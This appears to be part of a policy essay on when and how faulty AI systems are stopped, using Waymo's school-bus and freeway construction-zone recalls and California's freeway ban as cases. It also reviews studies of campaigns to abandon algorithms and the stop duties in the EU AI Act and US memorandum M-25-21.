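By late January, Waymo's cars had committed at least four more violations in Austin since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025, Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. A software release from August can't explain any that took place in May, so there had probably been more than one fault all along.

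### A wrong answer from Michigan

One violation after the recall was unrelated to the fault Waymo had corrected. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator, the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars in uncertain situations: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

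The Waymo and five ordinary passenger cars passed the bus that morning. Four of the cars passed while the Waymo was waiting, and one followed it. The software had done better than the drivers around it until a person told it, in effect, to go. As with the British police officers who were supposed to catch false face matches, the human check was part of the system and could fail too. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent in December, had already required Waymo to describe in detail the role of remote assistance around school buses.

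Something did improve after January. On 9 November 2026, Waymo said it had received no citations over school buses since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin recorded four violations in the roughly seven school weeks between the update and late January, or about 0.6 a week. At that rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 11 more in the roughly 20 school weeks since March, so luck is very unlikely to explain the absence of citations, provided that the cameras and the police were still catching violations.

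NHTSA was less satisfied, and that day it opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. It noted that most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after Waymo said the remedy was fully installed. Both statements can be true if the incidents happened mostly in the winter.

### Closed lanes on the freeways

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, while it was still updating its cars to deal with school buses. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana had called the Atlanta incident an "edge case" and said that on freeways "the edge cases are different".

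Roadworks were one of those different cases. Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones in the Phoenix area once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, and seven drove between the cones of a lane closure in the Bay Area on 18 May (The Washington Times, 2026). The next day Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until it could find and fix the causes, according to the recall filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026). According to the filing, Waymo had also imposed an earlier restriction, apparently after the Phoenix incidents, that lasted only until it had made some improvements.

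Waymo's Safety Board, a separate internal body, considered the matter on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall on 8 June (NHTSA, 2026). This time the cars were already off the freeways when Waymo filed its recall, which covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and put cars back on freeways on 25 June, according to a copy of the recall notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Public freeway rides resumed gradually from late July (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*).

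The new software didn't solve the problem. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* summarises filings which say that eight Waymos failed to recognise closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Three of them entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. The next day another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The same day, Waymo limited where its cars could go, to keep them away from closed lanes, but on 9 November three more drove into one. Waymo tightened the limits again on 10 and 11 November.

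Also on 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had continued after Waymo's corrective action in the spring (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day. Eight days later it filed a recall over closed freeway lanes, with no remedy ready, and another over a crash at a junction where an officer was directing traffic (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

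### What each demand changed

The four main interventions had very different effects.

| Intervention | Immediate effect on the road | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| School district's request, November 2025 | None, because Waymo refused | Nobody, as it never began |
| School bus recall, December 2025 | None, because the cars already had the new software | NHTSA can reopen the question |
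| Voluntary freeway pause, May 2026 | No public freeway rides for about two months | Waymo |
| California's order, November 2026 | No driverless Waymos on the state's freeways | The DMV |

The school bus recall became more important when violations continued. Waymo's filing had told the regulator, NHTSA, what the fault was and said when the company had corrected it, so NHTSA had a specific claim to check. The district's request gave nobody similar leverage over Waymo, though it did prompt NHTSA's email about a recall.

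California's order is hard to separate from Waymo's own pause, because both began on the same day and Waymo had already been tightening its limits. Waymo might have left the freeways without the order, as it did in May. The clearest difference is in how the stop ends. In the summer, Waymo decided for itself that its software was good enough to go back, but now it has to satisfy the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Waymo's earlier judgement proved wrong within about ten weeks, so it is fair for someone else to make the next one.

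The order applies only in California, as Potter (2026) points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, so Waymo can return to freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin whenever it chooses. Austin's schools had no regulator like the DMV to turn to. Mark MacCarthy, a technology-policy researcher quoted by Blad, explains that federal law sets standards for vehicles and leaves states to regulate how drivers behave, including computerised ones. Texas places fewer restrictions on driverless cars than California does. The NTSB, which investigated the bus incidents, can recommend changes but can't enforce them.

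California's local officials have no more control over robotaxis than Austin's. Baron quotes a state senator who, before the freeway service began, had complained about their lack of control.

### How small a partial stop can be

Every stop in Waymo's record was partial. Even in November 2026, its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. A partial stop keeps most of a system's benefit, but someone must be able to tell where the fault arises.

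School buses run at known hours on known routes, but freeway lanes can close overnight or after a crash, and Waymo's cars were bad at recognising closed lanes. That may be why the limits of 6 November failed within three days. Barring the cars from every freeway is crude but sets a clear boundary.

Waymo had similar trouble with flooded roads. By 20 April, every affected car had stricter weather limits while engineers worked on a full remedy (NHTSA, 2026). But in May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports.

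Wide restrictions are expensive for operators. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, welcomed California's firmness but said that airport trips, which depend on freeways, are "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock" (WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026)). Without freeways, rides can also take longer and be less competitive with Uber or Lyft on price (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026)).

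### Does a good average answer a known fault?

Waymo has a strong argument against taking its cars off the road, which is that the people who would drive instead are worse drivers. Sataua reports the company's claim that, over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer that caused serious injuries, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. These are Waymo's own figures, but independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

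If the 82% figure is right, human drivers would have about five and a half times as many injury crashes (1/0.18) over the same miles. A general halt would then lead to more injuries, as would switching off any degraded system whose fallback is more dangerous.

None of the school bus violations in Austin led to a collision. A Waymo did hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, after she ran out from behind a double-parked car, but she had only minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14, according to its own model.

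The average may not describe Waymo's current cars. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of those miles were driven by versions no longer in use. The August 2025 release, for example, introduced dangerous behaviour around school buses that earlier versions, by Waymo's account, did not have.

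The average is also a poor guide to specific situations. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, claimed that after the November update the cars performed better around school buses than human drivers did. Human drivers set a low standard, though. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that they illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year in the United States, and Peña put the figure for Austin at more than 10,000 a year before a recent improvement.

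But before the correction, Waymo's 1.5 violations a week would have come to about 54 over a 36-week school year, or half a per cent of Austin's 10,000 violations. If Waymo's cars made up less than half a per cent of the traffic meeting stopped buses, they were doing worse than human drivers. NHTSA asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would settle the question. In public, Peña has said only that such encounters happen thousands of times a week across the country.

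Even a fair comparison with human drivers would not settle whether to allow a known fault to continue, because the choice isn't only between all of Waymo's trips and none of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers making all of Waymo's trips in a city would cause 100 injury crashes a year, and that Waymo causes 18. Of those 18, two come from a fault that a partial stop would avoid, and the other 16 are spread evenly over all trips. If human drivers take over a share x of the trips, the total becomes:

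16(1 − x) + 100x = 16 + 84x

This is lower than 18 if x is below 2/84, or 2.4%. A restriction that avoids the fault by removing 1% of trips cuts the total to 16.8, while one that has to remove 10% raises it to 24.4. The excellent average is therefore a good argument against a broad stop but not against a narrow one.

Austin's schools asked for a broad pause, with hours that add up to eight hours and ten minutes, or 34% of the day, and include both rush hours. By this arithmetic, Waymo was right to refuse if all injuries count equally. But a car that passes a stopped school bus could kill a child. If each crash from the fault counted as much as 20 ordinary ones, the limit on x would rise to 40/84, or 48%, and the district's request would be reasonable. Sneed's remark about risk assessment suggests the two sides may have disagreed about something like this weighting.

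They could also have considered a partial stop. Waymo might have kept its cars off streets with scheduled school bus stops for a few minutes at a time, or required two remote assistants to agree before a car moved past anything that looked like a school bus. Either measure would have inconvenienced few passengers, and the second could have prevented the violation of 12 January. A company that declines a request as too broad has good reason to offer something narrower, but neither the district's account nor Waymo's public replies mention such an offer.

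Waymo's average is weaker evidence about freeway driving, because it covers all of the company's driving up to June 2026, and public freeway rides had been running for only about six months when they stopped in May. Passengers who can't take the freeway may also still ride with Waymo on ordinary streets, so the alternative isn't always a human driver.

Nobody has reported an injury from the 24 incidents in closed lanes, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn. There were also 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger, and by the same formula, 24 incidents are too few to rule out a 12% chance of injury each time a car enters a closed lane. Road workers are most at risk there, and they get no benefit from the ride.

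A fault also does more damage as a fleet grows. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, yet accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road. The December 2025 recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 each. If a fault causes the same number of incidents per car, the larger fleet will have 46% more incidents.

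### How campaigns against AI systems succeed

Most disputes over AI systems are about software that makes decisions about people, and critics often want to end its use. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 systems that people had campaigned to abolish. The researchers found these cases through research articles, three databases of AI incidents and conversations with activists and academics, then built a timeline for each from public sources. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the other 16.

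"The Fall of an Algorithm" (Johnson et al., 2024) identifies six phases in campaigns to make organisations abandon an algorithmic system. People discover that the system exists or does harm, diagnose what is wrong with it, and disseminate what they have found. A dialogue with the owners follows, then a decision to repair the system, drop it or change nothing. The last phase, called death, covers what happens after an organisation drops the system. Campaigns can skip phases or return to earlier ones.

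Publicity often led owners to stop a system. Oregon had spent four years working on a tool for screening child-abuse reports when it decided to drop it, two weeks after the Associated Press published a story. Owners also acted faster when the people affected were customers. People whom an agency scores or watches may not know that the system exists. In Pittsburgh, officials tried out a predictive-policing program for more than a year before the public heard of it.

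Independent tests were effective too, but outsiders often can't run a system or see its data. In Missouri, critics got around this by having nurses fill in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed formula would change the patients' home care. Austin's schools had an unusual advantage because cameras on their own buses recorded Waymo's violations.

The main obstacle inside organisations was dependence on the system. Owners could withdraw a chatbot easily, but when courts ruled against programs that decided who received care, officials had to build a new process in a hurry. Dependence was also an obstacle with Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Johnson and colleagues advise owners to plan and budget for doing without a system before they have to stop using it.

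Owners chose to end most of the 24 systems. Courts and regulators could force a reluctant owner to stop, but they were slow. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement over cuts to home care. New laws banning a particular use worked faster than lawsuits based on older laws.

Ending the use of a system rarely undid the harm it had caused. In most cases nobody reviewed the decisions it had already made, and a supplier that lost one customer could keep selling to others. After Los Angeles police dropped PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur, the supplier changed its name and stayed in business.

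The study can't show how often campaigns succeed. Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented cases, and counted a system as abandoned if even one of its users had given it up. Their conclusions about what speeds up a campaign come from comparing case histories, with no statistical test. They also relied on the reasons owners gave in public, and suspected there were others, such as pressure from shareholders.

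### The reasons that stay inside

In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems. They identified six kinds of reason from a review of academic papers, journalism and industry reports, then applied them to two sets of cases. The first set was 91 abandoned systems, found among 2,109 entries in a public database of AI controversies. The second was 12 projects described in an anonymous survey of 28 people who work on AI, whose organisations had dropped them. A case could have several reasons.

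| Reason | Public incidents (91) | Survey projects (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from users, staff or critics | 45 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 | 11 |
| Organisational reasons, such as changed priorities | 10 | 8 |
| Lack of money, skills or computing power | 4 | 6 |

(For four of the public figures, Chappidi and Singh's text and table disagree, most of all on organisational reasons, where the text has three. Their published survey totals also include five projects that practitioners thought their organisations should have dropped but didn't. The right-hand column here leaves those out.)

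Ethical concerns appear in nearly nine out of ten public cases but only a quarter of the survey's. Chappidi and Singh acknowledge that much of this gap comes from where the cases were found. The public cases came from a database of controversies, which collects ethical complaints but misses projects that end quietly because they run out of data. Nine of the 12 survey projects also ended while staff were still defining the problem, gathering data or testing the model. The survey therefore provides a lot of evidence about why organisations abandon systems during development, but very little about why they switch off systems that people already rely on.

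Even in a public case, an organisation may stop a system for reasons other than its critics' ethical objections. Critics attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, for producing misinformation. When Stanford took down the public version, a spokesperson mentioned the cost of keeping it online. Chappidi and Singh suggest that people who want a system stopped should draw attention to its costs, including those of lawsuits and regulatory inquiries.

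That is sensible advice for reaching the point at which an owner will stop a system, because an owner who bears little of the harm may still pay the whole legal bill. But it could backfire, because an owner who drops a system for being expensive can bring it back when it gets cheaper. Several people in the survey expected their organisations to revive abandoned projects when they had more time or staff.

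### Laws that require a stop

Some laws now make the organisation that uses an AI system responsible for stopping it, even if no one has campaigned against it. Article 26(5) of the European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess claims for benefits or help the police. The organisation using the system (the "deployer") must monitor it. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the national authority without undue delay. A deployer that breaks this duty risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

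The duty would suit a system like Robodebt better than a driverless taxi, because the act leaves road vehicles largely to separate rules. The duty isn't in force yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May the EU's lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 26(5) applies as soon as a deployer has reason to think there may be a risk. But the act gives no figure for how much risk is too much, and the organisation that wants to keep using the system makes the first judgement. A manager who bears little of the harm could decide in good faith that the risk is acceptable. The duty to inform the authority helps only once somebody inside has admitted that there is a problem. The article also doesn't cover how the work would be done in the meantime, so a hospital that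 complied fully might suspend a flawed alert and leave its patients with nothing better.

The United States has a comparable rule for its federal agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued on 3 April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to meet minimum practices, which include testing a system before use, assessing its likely impact, monitoring it, training the staff who work with it and giving people a way to appeal. An agency has to stop using a system that doesn't comply.

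This works more like an airline's minimum equipment list than the European duty does. An official only has to decide whether someone has done the required work, not whether the system is dangerous. That is easier to check, though an agency could complete every step and still run a harmful system.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The agency must review each waiver every year, report it to the budget office and publish a summary. That is more discipline than NASA applied to its shuttle waivers. But "critical operations" is a broad phrase, and the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to keep the system.

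Shortly before the deadline passed on 3 April 2026, some agencies still had much to do. In January the Department of Homeland Security published its inventory of AI systems, which included Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by their faces. The entry for Immigration and Customs Enforcement listed the app as high-impact and already in use, although the agency had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring plans.
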